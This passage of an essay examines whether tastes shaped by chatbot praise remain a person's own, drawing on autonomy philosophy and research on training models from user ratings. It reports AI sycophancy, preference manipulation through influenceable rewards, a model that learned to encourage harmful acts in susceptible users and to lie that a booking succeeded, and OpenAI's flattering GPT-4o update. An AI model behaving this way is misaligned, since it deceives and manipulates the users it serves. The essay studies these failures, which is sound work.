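These companion studies measured loneliness, mood, attachment and use. None measured whether people wrote, drew or composed more, whether they enjoyed doing so when no chatbot was available, or whether their personal goals had changed. Loneliness is a poor substitute for these measures because a lonely person may write a great deal, and may write less if they start spending that time talking to a companion.

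Even the most relevant studies either combined the relevant questions with others or didn't ask them. Zhang and colleagues used a wellbeing questionnaire that covers learning, accomplishment and relationships, but their main results use one overall score. Kirk and colleagues measured intentions to seek AI companionship, which are preferences about AI and not about other parts of a person's life. When an app changes or closes, its users lose a source of approval, much as Deci's students stopped being paid. Studies of Replika and Soulmate asked users about grief, but not about what they did afterwards.

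The best related evidence comes from people who mostly did not use AI for company. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, recruited 625 regular ChatGPT users, 84 per cent of whom used it mainly for productivity, and randomly assigned them to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. A browser extension blocked the sites. The two-week group became slightly less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations, and saw more people in person. Some said they had asked family, friends or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI. Time spent working did not detectably change.

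Two weeks after the trial, the people who had gone longer without AI also felt more competent and more autonomous, by 0.18 standard deviations each. If scores follow a bell curve, that difference would move an average person to about the 57th percentile. Cognitive evaluation theory links two needs, competence and autonomy, to intrinsic motivation, so this result is more relevant to creative work than any finding about loneliness. *Self-Expansion Through AI* (2026) examines a third need, feeling connected to others, in people with AI companions.

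Zhao and colleagues' result doesn't show that AI praise lowers intrinsic motivation, because people who give up ChatGPT lose its help, information and compliments together. Doing more tasks unaided is an obvious reason to feel more competent. Neither difference was reliable when the two weeks ended, and only 442 of the 625 people answered the later survey. People who went two weeks without AI for an $80 bonus may also have felt proud of their self-control. The questions were about people's lives in general, so a poet could have felt more capable at work without being any keener to write.

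## Philosophical accounts of when a preference is one's own

A study could find that someone's tastes had changed without settling whether the new tastes were their own. Philosophers usually treat that question as part of personal autonomy, which means governing oneself.

Suppose that the harbour poet has always written melancholy poems, some of them long. On an app where every reader is a bot, the poet posts a few short, cheerful poems and gets much more enthusiastic replies. The poet writes more of them to get those replies, much as the Reddit awards led people to write more of what had won. A year later the poet's taste has changed too, and they prefer reading and writing short, cheerful poems to long, sad ones.

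### Endorsing the preference

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt distinguished first-order desires, such as wanting to write a cheerful poem, from second-order desires, which are about one's own desires. On his view, people act freely when the desire that moves them is one they wholeheartedly want to be moved by. An addict who wishes the craving had no power over them fails this test. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) points out that an addict who has no objection to the craving passes a strict version of such views.

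The poet's new preference is therefore their own if they want it to guide their writing, but not if they keep wishing they could stop turning out these jingles, however many they write. In *Recommended Selves*, Brown (2026) gives the similar example of a lawyer who chose the career to please her parents but wants to paint. She goes to the office every day, so anyone judging by her behaviour would think she wanted to be a lawyer.

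Gerald Dworkin defined autonomy as a capacity to reflect critically on one's preferences and to accept them or try to change them in light of higher-order values. The poet needn't have reflected in this way already. Colburn (2011) argues in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* that it is enough if people would endorse what they are doing if they thought about it. Otherwise, a scientist who devoted her life to curing cancer without ever examining her values would not count as autonomous.

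The main objection here is that the endorsement may come from the same influence as the preference. Suppose the bots also tell the poet that a writer who lifts people's spirits is refreshing. The poet may then come to approve of being a cheerful poet for no better reason than they came to like cheerful poems. Asking whether the poet approves of this approval raises the same question again, and so on without end.

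Marilyn Friedman's example, which Colburn discusses, shows that the higher-order desire can be the less authentic one. A woman brought up to obey her husband does not want to wash the dishes, but she also wants to be rid of her disobedient desires. Friedman thinks she may be more autonomous if she acts on her desire not to wash the dishes and tries to revise her desire to be rid of it. Likewise, if sad lines keep appearing in the poet's drafts and the poet disapproves of them and cuts them, those lines may be a better guide to what the poet cares about than the disapproval is.

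Christman (1991) argues in *Autonomy and Personal History* that a preference isn't shown to be someone's own by fitting with the rest of their desires and values, because someone could manipulate a person so thoroughly that all their desires fitted together. If the bots had also changed the poet's taste in music, friends and holidays, the new preference would fit perfectly.

### How the preference arose

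A second poet might have exactly the same tastes and opinions today, but have come to love cheerful verse by reading a lot of it. Nothing in the present distinguishes the two poets, so anyone who thinks the preference belongs more fully to the second must be relying on a difference in their pasts.

In Christman's account, whether a preference is one's own depends partly on how it developed. Mele (1993) quotes the account's three conditions in *History and Personal Autonomy*. First, the person did not resist the development of the desire when paying attention to it, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, this lack of resistance is not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, the person's reflection was at least minimally rational and involved no self-deception.

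To apply the account, suppose that three months into the year the poet had noticed that they were dropping long poems because these seldom drew enthusiastic replies from the bots. The preference meets the first condition if the poet would have carried on untroubled, but not if they would have been appalled. The second condition might fail if so many replies came so quickly that the poet had no time to work out what they thought. The third would fail if the poet had insisted that they were writing cheerful poems purely for love of the form, while checking for replies every few minutes.

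Mele noted that the third condition covers only reflection on how the desire developed. A poet might have thought sensibly about the change at the time but now refuse to consider any criticism of cheerful verse. Christman accepted that people must also be minimally rational about the desire now.

Christman admitted two further problems in *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993). What someone would have thought of a change in themselves can depend on chance. The poet might have objected to the change on the day a magazine rejected them and welcomed it a day later. People can also feel differently about a skill and about how they learned it. Christman's example is someone who loves being able to play the piano but hates how their old teacher taught them. The poet might similarly treasure their light verse but be embarrassed to have learned it from bots.

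Christman later asked whether people who reflected on how they acquired a trait would feel alienated from it and unable to fit it into an acceptable story of their life. This test handles the piano player better, because someone can dislike the lessons without feeling alienated from the music. It also allows for people who choose an influence because of how it will change them. A poet tired of being gloomy could download the app hoping that cheerful company would change their writing, and be delighted when it did.

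### Adapting to what is available

*Sour Grapes* (Elster, 1983) describes another way preferences can form outside a person's control. In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls a preference adaptive when people adjust what they want to fit what they believe they can get. The poet may have found that long, sad poems never get a warm reply, and concluded that long poems are self-indulgent anyway.

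Elster is concerned with the use of such preferences to justify how things are shared out. Nobody can defend keeping the grapes from the fox by saying that he doesn't want them, because he stopped wanting them only when he thought he couldn't have them. By the same reasoning, the app's makers could not defend bots that ignore sad poems by saying that users now prefer cheerful poems.

But Elster approves of character planning, in which people recognise their limits and deliberately cultivate desires they can satisfy. He observes that planning tends to make people like the available options more, while adaptation tends to make them devalue the options they can't have, often more than necessary. A poet who has learned to enjoy epigrams therefore looks more like a planner than one who has started sneering at elegies.

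Colburn thinks Elster never properly explains why one process is worse for autonomy than the other. His own explanation is that adaptation involves covert influence, which explains a person's preference only as long as they don't know about it. He borrows an example in which a cinema flashes single-frame advertisements for ice cream during a film. People leave their seats wanting ice cream and suppose they simply like it. If someone tells them about the advertisements, they may find their own reasons for wanting it or come to see the desire as an unwelcome craving. In either case, the advertisements no longer fully explain the desire.

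The poet reads every word of the bots' praise, so the praise is not covert in that sense, but its effect on the poet's taste could still be. The poet may sincerely believe that short poems are better, yet be unable to keep believing it after seeing how much the replies influenced that belief. A poet who can say "I got into these because the bots loved them, and I'm glad I did" is not under covert influence, at least as far as that explanation goes.

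Other philosophers defend adaptation itself. People come to like the food they grew up with and the careers open to them, and they would hardly be better off pining for the alternatives. On this view, an adaptive preference can be rational, depending on how the person appraises it. Even Elster's chapter opens with a verse in which La Fontaine asks whether the fox didn't do better than to complain. A poet with no audience for long poems might reasonably make the best of short ones. This defence does not answer the earlier worry that the influence may have shaped the appraisal too. One can also still criticise the company, because it could change the setting that makes the bots indifferent to sad poems.

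### Whether warm words can capture values

C. Thi Nguyen's idea of value capture covers changes that people make openly and gladly. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) sets out three conditions. Someone has rich or subtle values, or is still developing them. They enter a setting that offers an explicit and usually simplified version of some value. That version comes to dominate their reasoning in the relevant part of life, and they do not adapt it to themselves. Nguyen's opening example is a couple on holiday who skipped the opera and cancelled dinners with a friend because they had not met the step goals on their Fitbits.

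Nguyen allows that captured people may have consented and may pursue the new value wholeheartedly, so a poet could pass Frankfurt's test and still be a case of value capture. He thinks the harm is that the new value fits them poorly. People normally try out a goal, notice whether it leaves them engaged or bored, and adjust it. Nguyen was miserable when he tried to climb ever harder rock faces, and became happy when he started looking for elegant moves instead. People can't easily adjust a metric this way, because institutions need it to mean the same thing for everyone.

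Praise in words seems less dangerous than a metric, and Nguyen's comparison of grades with written comments supports this. A teacher can comment on clarity in one essay and originality in another, and can consider what each student wants to achieve, whereas a grade reduces everything to one scale. A poet can likewise tell a chatbot what they want a poem to do, argue with its answer or ask for harsher criticism, none of which is possible with a like count. Nguyen compares adopting a metric to agreeing to a software licence, which people must accept in full or reject.

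However, value capture does not require numbers. In an interview quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), Nguyen describes the simplified version of a value as "typically quantified", which leaves room for other kinds. It matters more whether the simplified version is fixed and people adopt it unchanged. SocialAI's repetitive replies are nearly as fixed as a metric, so a poet who sees thirty bots call one poem "gorgeous" and another merely "nice" has something very close to a score.

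Words may be harder to resist than numbers in one respect. Most people can see, on reflection, that a step count is not the same as health. But many poets hope to write "moving" work, so a poet may not notice that the bots apply the word to anything cheerful and short.

The poet might also keep saying that they value honesty and craft, but judge each poem by how much the bots gushed. Nguyen calls this application capture, and gives the example of academics who still say they care about truth but judge each of their papers by its citations. It would not be value capture if the poet used the replies only as a rough guide, checked them against their own judgement and ignored them when they were misleading. Nguyen suspects, though, that many cases of capture begin with harmless guides. The experiments on flattery did not test whether machine praise often leads to value capture.

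### Tastes formed among other people

A sceptic could say that all this describes ordinary life, since every poet learned what a good poem is from parents, teachers, friends and books. Christman writes that "no person is self-made". Deliberate influence is not always suspect either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) traces the idea that education should shape desires back to Aristotle, and notes that modern institutions still try to instil fairness, tolerance and self-control.

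Relational accounts of autonomy start from the fact that other people shape what we value. Feminist philosophers developed many of these accounts in response to the picture of a free person as someone independent of everyone else. Nguyen once argued that value capture is wrong because it violates autonomy, but abandoned that argument after reading this literature. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), most adults must count as autonomous in the basic sense that gives them a say over their own lives. If acquiring a taste through praise made it inauthentic, hardly anyone would have tastes of their own.

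Baumann (2008), in *Reconsidering Relational Autonomy*, distinguishes accounts on which relationships help to cause autonomy from accounts on which they are part of what autonomy is. If other people's support matters because it helps a person to trust their own judgement, a bot could also support a timid poet's autonomy by giving them this confidence. But if autonomy partly consists in having a certain standing among other people, a bot's approval presumably can't provide it. Even on the first view, confidence is valuable only up to a point, because a brash teenager, or a poet whom bots have never criticised, may trust their own judgement far more than they should.

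Outside influences can also help people understand themselves. Brown imagines Hao, a bisexual man long married to a woman, whose social media feed fills up with LGBTQ+ content. This leads Hao to ask how much his bisexuality matters to him, and he answers the question himself. The poet might also ask whether they are funnier than they had thought. But Hao may be seeing this content only because of his neighbourhood, and the bots may praise every cheerful poem. The poet's question is still worth asking, but the bots' replies are poor evidence for the answer. Brown therefore wants platforms to explain their recommendations, as a friend can explain their advice.

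A machine audience is therefore not obviously worse than a patron, a teacher or a market. In some ways a patron is worse, since a poet who writes cheerful verse for a duke may lose their income if they stop, whereas the harbour poet can delete the app. But the duke's poet knows that the duke has particular tastes, and can satisfy them while privately preferring something else. Praise that seems to come from many independent readers is easier to mistake for the truth about what makes poetry good.

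A teacher sets out to change a student's taste, but a good one hopes the student will eventually disagree. Nguyen suspects that the friend who taught him to love jazz would have been disappointed if his taste still matched hers ten years later. By contrast, a company that earns money when people use its chatbot has a reason to want the poet to keep needing its replies. This objection is to the company's purpose, so it would not apply to a chatbot that a school ran to teach poetry.

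Markets don't exist to help poets develop, and they can standardise taste as thoroughly as any app. But a sale usually means that somebody wanted the poem. A poet who turns to cheerful verse because they like giving readers pleasure has a good reason if real people are buying it. On an app full of bots, the poem cheers nobody up, so a poet who has forgotten this is acting on a false belief, and one who remembers it needs another reason for the change. This seems to be the clearest way in which a wholly artificial audience is worse than a market, and it doesn't apply to a chatbot that helps with poems meant for people.

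### Values that people cannot judge beforehand

Christman's original test depends partly on what the poet would have thought as the change took place, but the poet may have known too little about light verse at that point to judge it. L. A. Paul discusses a more dramatic version of this problem in her work on transformative experience. People who have never had a child can't fully know what it will be like for them, and having one may change what they care about. They may reach opposite verdicts before and after the change, and neither verdict is neutral.

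One response is to find out how similar people fared. Brown cites decision theorists who consider this a rational way to make important choices, but notes that Paul and Richard Pettigrew have debated the point. The harbour poet could ask others who had moved from elegies to light verse whether they were glad they had. Their answers would be weaker evidence if the same bots had encouraged them all.

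Agnes Callard's work on aspiration concerns people who are trying to acquire a value they don't yet fully grasp. According to Nguyen, she requires that they begin by wanting to become the kind of person who has that value. If the poet suspects they are missing something in light verse and wants to learn to appreciate it, they are aspiring, and the bots' encouragement might help them through their first clumsy attempts. A poet who only wants replies is not aspiring to anything in poetry, though they may begin to once they notice how hard it is to end a four-line poem well. If they later have better reasons for liking light verse, it would be unfair to discount that taste because of their original motive.

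### Signs that researchers could look for

In one test these accounts suggest, researchers could switch off the replies, tell the poet that the replies won't come back, and see what the poet writes over the following months. The free-choice measure records how much people do, and this test would extend it to what kind of thing they choose to make. If the poet kept writing short, cheerful poems, new replies would evidently not be the only reason.

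But habits and adaptive preferences can both outlast whatever created them, so persistence doesn't prove that the poet would endorse the change. Stopping doesn't prove that the preference wasn't the poet's own, either, because someone with their own love of comedy may still need an audience to tell jokes. Researchers could offer the poet human readers with varied tastes, to see whether the poet had lost interest in cheerful poems or only in writing without readers.

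Another test is to tell the poet where the preference came from. The researchers could reveal that the bots were set to praise short, cheerful poems more. They could then ask the poet to rank a mixed set of poems and say whether they are happy with how their taste has changed. Christman discusses Robert Young's similar proposal that people are autonomous if they still identify with a desire after learning what produced it. He objects that severe enough conditioning could make people identify with the desire even then.

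Disclosure can also change what the researchers are trying to measure. On Colburn's account, a poet who learns of a covert influence and finds new reasons for the preference may make it their own only then. Another poet might reject a taste they had been happy with because they felt foolish that bots had deceived them. Repeating the questions a few weeks later would at least show whether the embarrassment had passed.

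In their study of conversations with Claude, Sharma and colleagues used regret as one sign that people had acted against their own values. They found signs of this in 0.018 per cent of conversations. Some people had sent messages that Claude had drafted and later said things like "it wasn't me". Regret is useful in such cases because people can compare the message with what they would have written themselves. It is less useful for a gradual change of taste, which people may never regret.

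Researchers could also examine the poet's reasons. They would ask the poet, with all replies hidden, why one poem is better than another. People who knew nothing about the poet's history would then sort the answers into those about the work, such as "The last line turns the joke around," and those about its reception, such as "that one did really well." The questions should concern particular poems, because application capture can leave a person's general statements about their values unchanged.

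Some excellent poets can't explain their judgements, and this test would wrongly count against them. Other poets may have picked up both their preference and their explanation for it from the bots. To check for this, researchers could include a short, cheerful poem with a clumsy last line. A poet who claims to care about endings but ranks that poem highly is probably not choosing for the reason they give. Reasons that concern readers aren't always suspect. Someone who writes a funny poem for a friend in hospital is right to care whether the friend laughs.

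The tests could also conflict. Suppose the poet keeps writing cheerful poems without replies and explains well what makes them good, but is dismayed to learn how the bots shaped the preference. Someone who thinks a preference's history determines whether it is one's own may say that this one is not fully the poet's, while someone who thinks of Christman's piano player may say that it is, and that the poet merely dislikes how it formed. More observations of the poet would not settle this, because the two disagree about what makes a preference a person's own.

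## What happens when AI learns from preferences it has shaped

Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings have to decide which preferences to trust, even if philosophers never agree on what makes a preference someone's own. Suppose the harbour poet shows a chatbot a draft, reads its reply and clicks the thumbs-up button. The developer trains the next version on many such clicks, and that version replies to the poet's later drafts. If the earlier replies changed what the poet likes to hear, the poet's later clicks partly reflect the chatbot's own influence. Because developers pool ratings, even a writer who never used the old version may get replies that suit tastes it created.

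The ratings may record what people like in the moment but would not stand by an hour later. The replies may also change what people like, so that they stand by ratings they would once have rejected. Asking people to think before they rate might correct for momentary approval, but it would not undo a change in taste, because they would still be judging by their new taste.

### Four drafts and two ways to reply

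Suppose the chatbot can give candid feedback or flattery, and the poet rates each reply by how approving and how useful it is. Out of 10, candid feedback scores 2 for approval and 8 for usefulness, while flattery scores 8 for approval and 2 for usefulness. If w is the weight the poet puts on approval, the ratings are

candid = 2w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 6w

flattering = 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w.

The poet prefers candour when w is below 0.5 and flattery when it is above 0.5.

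Momentary approval can mislead the developer even if the poet never changes. Suppose w is 0.2 when the poet thinks carefully but 0.6 in the first minute after reading a reply. The poet would rate flattery at 5.6 and candour at 4.4 in that first minute, but flattery at 3.2 and candour at 6.8 after some thought. Using the quick ratings would train the model to flatter.

Suppose instead that flattery changes the poet. The weight the poet puts on approval starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.2 after each flattering reply, up to a maximum of 0.8. Candid replies don't change it. Over four drafts, each candid reply scores 5.6, while the flattering replies score 4.4, 5.6, 6.8 and 6.8. Which approach is better depends on which preferences the developer uses to calculate the total.

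| Preferences used for scoring | Weight on approval | Always candid | Always flattering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those the poet has at each draft | 0.4, rising with flattery | 22.4 | 23.6 |
| Those the poet had at the start | 0.4 | 22.4 | 17.6 |
| Those the poet ends up with | 0.4 after candour, 0.8 after flattery | 22.4 | 27.2 |
| Those the poet would have after careful thought | 0.2 | 27.2 | 12.8 |

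A system that maximises ratings as they come in will flatter the poet from the start. It loses 1.2 points on the first draft, breaks even on the second and gains 1.2 on each of the last two. No mixture of candour and flattery earns more over the four drafts. The system can do this without intending to change the poet, because it only has to find that flattery leads to higher totals.

The flattered poet, with a weight of 0.8, would rate four candid replies at only 12.8 in total, and so would be glad to have had the flattery. A poet who had received only candid replies would be just as glad to have had those.

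### Influenceable reward functions

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give this problem a general form. Researchers usually model an AI system's choices with a set of world states, a set of actions and a fixed reward function that scores each action. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action a can change both the world state s and θ:

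(next s, next θ) depends on (s, θ, a).

The score for the action is then R_θ(s, a, next s), so the same person can score the same action differently at different times. In the poet's case, θ is the weight w. Carroll and colleagues call a situation normatively ambiguous if no way of behaving is best under every θ the system could bring about. The poet's situation is ambiguous because candour is best at a weight of 0.4 and flattery is best at 0.8.

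In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want them if he became a believer. He rates the first exposure −100 and each later one 100. A system that maximises the total of Bob's ratings over three or more steps will therefore turn him into a conspiracy theorist.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight definitions of alignment that someone might use in such cases.

| Definition | Which preferences count | Main problem |
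|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | Those the person has at the end | Ignores earlier objections to the change |
| Initial reward | Those the person had at the start | Can lock them in, or satisfy them at great cost to the later person |
| Natural-shifts reward | Those the person would have had without the AI | Rules out improving on them, yet can still reward unwanted influence |
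| Constrained real-time reward | Those at each moment, if they develop just as they would without the AI | May permit little except doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | Present ones, with no regard for the future | Still rewards influence that pays off at once, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | A set that designers consider correct | Designers have to choose it, and pursuing it can still change the person |
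| ParetoUD | Every set the AI could bring about must rate its behaviour at least as highly as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

An AI that serves the preferences someone had at the start can still have a reason to change them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. His AI assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate it. A system that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Using the preferences he would have had without the AI gives the same result, since he would have gone on wanting to be a poet.

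ParetoUD avoids harming any version of the person but can forbid useful help. Suppose the harbour poet would rate getting no feedback at 5.5 per draft, whatever weight they put on approval. Flattery scores below 5.5 at a weight of 0.4, and candour does at 0.8. Every mixture of the two also scores below 5.5 at one weight or the other, so the rule leaves the poet with no feedback. Candour fails only because of the 0.8 weight, which the poet would never acquire without flattery. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very cautious, and suggest that if it permits only inaction, developers should ask whether to build the system.

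A simpler idea is to shorten the period over which a system adds up its rewards. This works in the poet's case, because candour earns more than praise over two drafts (11.2 to 10.0), the same over three and less over four. Carroll and colleagues prove a related result for simple cases with two possible preferences, where a change can't be reversed. If the system can earn a higher long-run average by changing the person than it could without changing them, it will always do so when the period is long enough. But a short period can also encourage harmful influence. Clickbait gets clicks today but loses the reader's trust later, and only a system that counts the later loss will avoid it. YouTube explored longer periods partly for this reason.

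The formal model can't show whether a given change is bad. If the chatbot gave lessons in metre instead of flattery, the poet might dislike the first lesson, come to care more about metre and rate the later lessons highly. The numbers could be the same as in the flattery example, yet most people would call the result an education. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about Bob, whose story they can rewrite so that the influence seems desirable. They also assume that the system knows people's preferences and how they change, so better measurement alone would not remove the failures they describe.

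*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) extends the problem from one user to whole populations whose values drift because of generational change or sudden shifts in their environment. It considers how closely AI should track people's current values when those values differ between people and spread through social networks. A chatbot that matches the current tastes of poets very closely could hold back a change in taste that they would otherwise have made together.

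### Ratings that favour agreement

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people's ratings could teach chatbots to agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports sycophancy in five AI assistants on four kinds of writing task. In existing data from human raters, people were more likely to prefer a response if it matched their views. People and reward models sometimes rated a well-written sycophantic answer above a correct one.

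Newer evidence suggests that raters' preference for agreement is weaker than this history implies. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, used a language model to grade how far responses in three datasets agreed with the user. In one dataset, raters chose the more agreeable response in 35.5 per cent of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9 per cent, a gap of 10.6 points. The gaps in the other two were 8.6 and 1.5 points. Much of the preference appeared in cases where the user was right and agreement was therefore appropriate.

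Whether raters favoured the more agreeable response depended on who they were and what instructions they had. When users made unjustified moral claims, people who voted on Chatbot Arena, an open website for comparing chatbots, favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points. Raters in Community Alignment, a dataset designed to capture diverse values in five countries, slightly favoured the less agreeable one. A developer could therefore reduce the pressure to flatter by choosing raters and instructions carefully. But the researchers did not train a model on the ratings, so they did not test how much this would help.

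Training can turn a small preference into a large habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual method, which makes a response more likely the higher its reward. In the simplest case, all responses that agree with a user's false claim earn one score and all corrections earn another. Training then changes the odds of agreement to

new odds = old odds × e^(β × gap),

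where the gap is how much more agreement earns and β is how hard the developer pushes for high scores. Suppose a model agrees with false claims 20 per cent of the time and agreement earns an extra 0.5. With β = 2, the odds rise from 0.25 to about 0.68, so the model agrees 40 per cent of the time. With β = 4, it agrees 65 per cent of the time. A model that almost never agrees with false claims to begin with changes very little.

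Shapira and colleagues found that such reward gaps were common and changed the model's behaviour in every setup they tested. Their analysis is about agreement with false beliefs, but the formula would apply equally to praise.

### Training directly on users' reactions

Users rate replies to their own problems, so they have a stake in the conversation that paid raters usually lack. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) simulated what could happen if developers trained models on users' reactions. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and had other language models play the users. After each round of conversations, they trained the model to produce more of what had earned a thumbs-up and less of what had earned a thumbs-down.

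In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to take drugs or do something else harmful, and the model learned to encourage them because some users rewarded it for doing so. When only 2 per cent of users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from their descriptions and behaved properly with nearly everyone else. A chatbot could similarly learn to flatter only insecure poets, who might be the most likely to believe it. It would still do well on a test that averaged flattery across all users.

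Williams and colleagues also tried to prevent the harm by mixing safety examples into the training data. Even when these made up three quarters of the data, they did little to stop the model from encouraging drug use, though they improved its scores on standard safety tests. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in some settings. In a setting where the chatbot's booking tool always failed, this filter stopped the chatbot from lying that a trip was booked. But the chatbot began talking users out of the trip instead, which the filter was less likely to catch.

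The simulated users followed instructions the researchers wrote, so the experiment shows that a model can exploit such weaknesses if they exist. It can't show how many people have them or that a chatbot changes what real people want.

A few months later, OpenAI had a similar problem with real users. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered users, supported their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's instructions two days later and then spent about a day restoring the previous version.

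The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes, including some to memory, together weakened the main reward that had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI did not publish how much weight it gave the clicks, and because it changed several things at once, no one can tell how much of the flattery the clicks caused.

Users who tried the update before its release seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and trusted the users' reactions. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

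In May 2025, OpenAI still considered user ratings useful, partly because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. It used them in training and in small trials of new models. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's personality block a release even when users liked the model in trials. Other developers who train on ratings would face the same risk. In Anthropic's sample of rated conversations, for example, those that could distort the user's judgement received approval more often than average.

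All of this is evidence about momentary approval. Sharma and colleagues' 2023 study and the Meta study used individual comparisons, and OpenAI withdrew its update within days. Neither the studies nor OpenAI's account showed that what a chatbot told people changed their later ratings. The best evidence of changed preferences comes from the four-week trial of British adults, in which people who talked to a warmer model became more interested in AI companionship than those who talked to a colder one. But nobody trained a new model on those changed preferences, so the trial didn't test how they would affect its behavior.

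Personalisation could create a faster feedback loop without any new training, because a chatbot can remember what a user is like and adjust its next reply. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models a paragraph about an invented user just before that user's message. With this description, the models wrongly agreed with the user about 7 percentage points more often. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude Opus 4.6 to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A description of a different person had little effect, so the models were evidently responding to details that fitted the user. A chatbot that remembered the harbour poet's love of cheerful verse might similarly become less likely to criticise it.

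### Waiting for the outcome

One way to avoid relying on momentary approval is to ask people for ratings after they know how things turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RLHS* with chatbots that advise shoppers. A shopper who wants a television with 8K resolution may be delighted to hear that a cheap model has it, then learn after buying it that it doesn't. If the shopper rates the chatbot before finding out, the false answer gets a better rating than a true one would.

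Liang and colleagues trained one chatbot on immediate ratings and another on ratings given after a language model had simulated what the shopper would buy and whether it met their needs. Language models also supplied the ratings for both. The simulation could be wrong, but the second chatbot could not improve its rating by making the shopper too optimistic, because what it said did not change what the simulated product could do.

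The researchers then had 200 people shop with one of the two chatbots. They scored each outcome on a scale from −1 for an unsuitable product, through 0 for no purchase, to 1 for a product that met the shopper's requirement at the lowest available price.

| Average result | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
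| Rating after learning the outcome (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| How well the purchase turned out | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret, judged by whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

People liked the two chatbots about equally before they knew the outcome, so immediate ratings would have given a developer no reason to prefer the honest one. This is strong evidence that waiting to ask until people know the outcome can correct their initial approval, at least for purchases with clear requirements.

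This approach is harder to apply to poetry. A magazine's decision may take months and depend on the editor's taste, and many poets never submit anything. A developer could simulate a careful reader's response, but the result would depend on which reader the simulation imitated. The experiment also can't show whether waiting helps when preferences change, because the researchers gave people a fixed requirement to look for.

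### Reflection and limits on influence

*Constructive Alignment* proposes letting AI systems pursue people's wellbeing only within limits on how they change people. One limit is reflective endorsement, which requires that people, looking back with their final preferences, would not much prefer things to have gone differently. This would rule out a month of flattery that a poet came to regret, but not the flattery in the example above, where the poet rates flattery at 27.2 and candour at 12.8.

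Another limit, bounded influence, is meant to cover such cases. It compares the person's preferences with those they would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention, and adds up the difference over time. If w_t is the poet's weight on approval before draft t and w*_t is what it would have been under the baseline, the total is

influence = |w_1 − w*_1| + |w_2 − w*_2| + |w_3 − w*_3| + |w_4 − w*_4|.

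With a baseline of 0.4, constant flattery puts the poet 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4 away from it, a total of 1.0. If the developer capped the total at 0.5, being candid every time would earn the highest ratings of any permitted approach. The proposal also caps the distance from the baseline at any one time.

Nobody has tested these limits on people, and no developer has the numbers needed for the calculation. Researchers can't observe how much a poet values approval, let alone how much the poet would have valued it without the chatbot. The limits would also treat a good teacher and a flatterer alike if they changed the poet by the same amount. *Constructive Alignment* suggests using a human tutor as the baseline for education, which would allow more change but requires someone to say what a good tutor would do. It also acknowledges that minimal intervention is a poor baseline for someone whose existing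 preferences come from addiction or discrimination.

A further limit would forbid a system from making people's factual beliefs less accurate. This is probably easier to apply, because a developer can check whether a chatbot falsely told the poet that a magazine accepts long poems. Whether a poem is "remarkable" is much less clearly a matter of fact.

### Principles and penalties

Developers can also write principles for a model's behavior and have another model grade its responses against them. But OpenAI already had a document discouraging sycophancy when it released the GPT-4o update, so a written principle does little unless developers test whether the model follows it.

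The wording of a principle can also make a model more likely to agree with users who are wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The instructions for social harmony included "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers trained some copies of a small Llama model to follow instructions promoting one of 20 such values, and others to follow instructions promoting its opposite. The first group wrongly agreed with users 39.9 per cent of the time on average, compared with 36.9 per cent for the second.

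The difference is small, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. Still, a developer who wants a chatbot to support young writers should probably specify that support includes telling them when an ending doesn't work.

Shapira and colleagues propose a more direct correction, which reduces the reward for agreement just enough to stop training from making sycophancy more common, while changing the rest of the model's behaviour as little as possible. But the developer has to recognise when a user's belief is false, and the correction does not remove sycophancy the model already had. To penalise praise in a similar way, a developer would need to measure how much praise a poem deserves, and even experienced teachers often disagree about that.

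### Looking at the whole relationship

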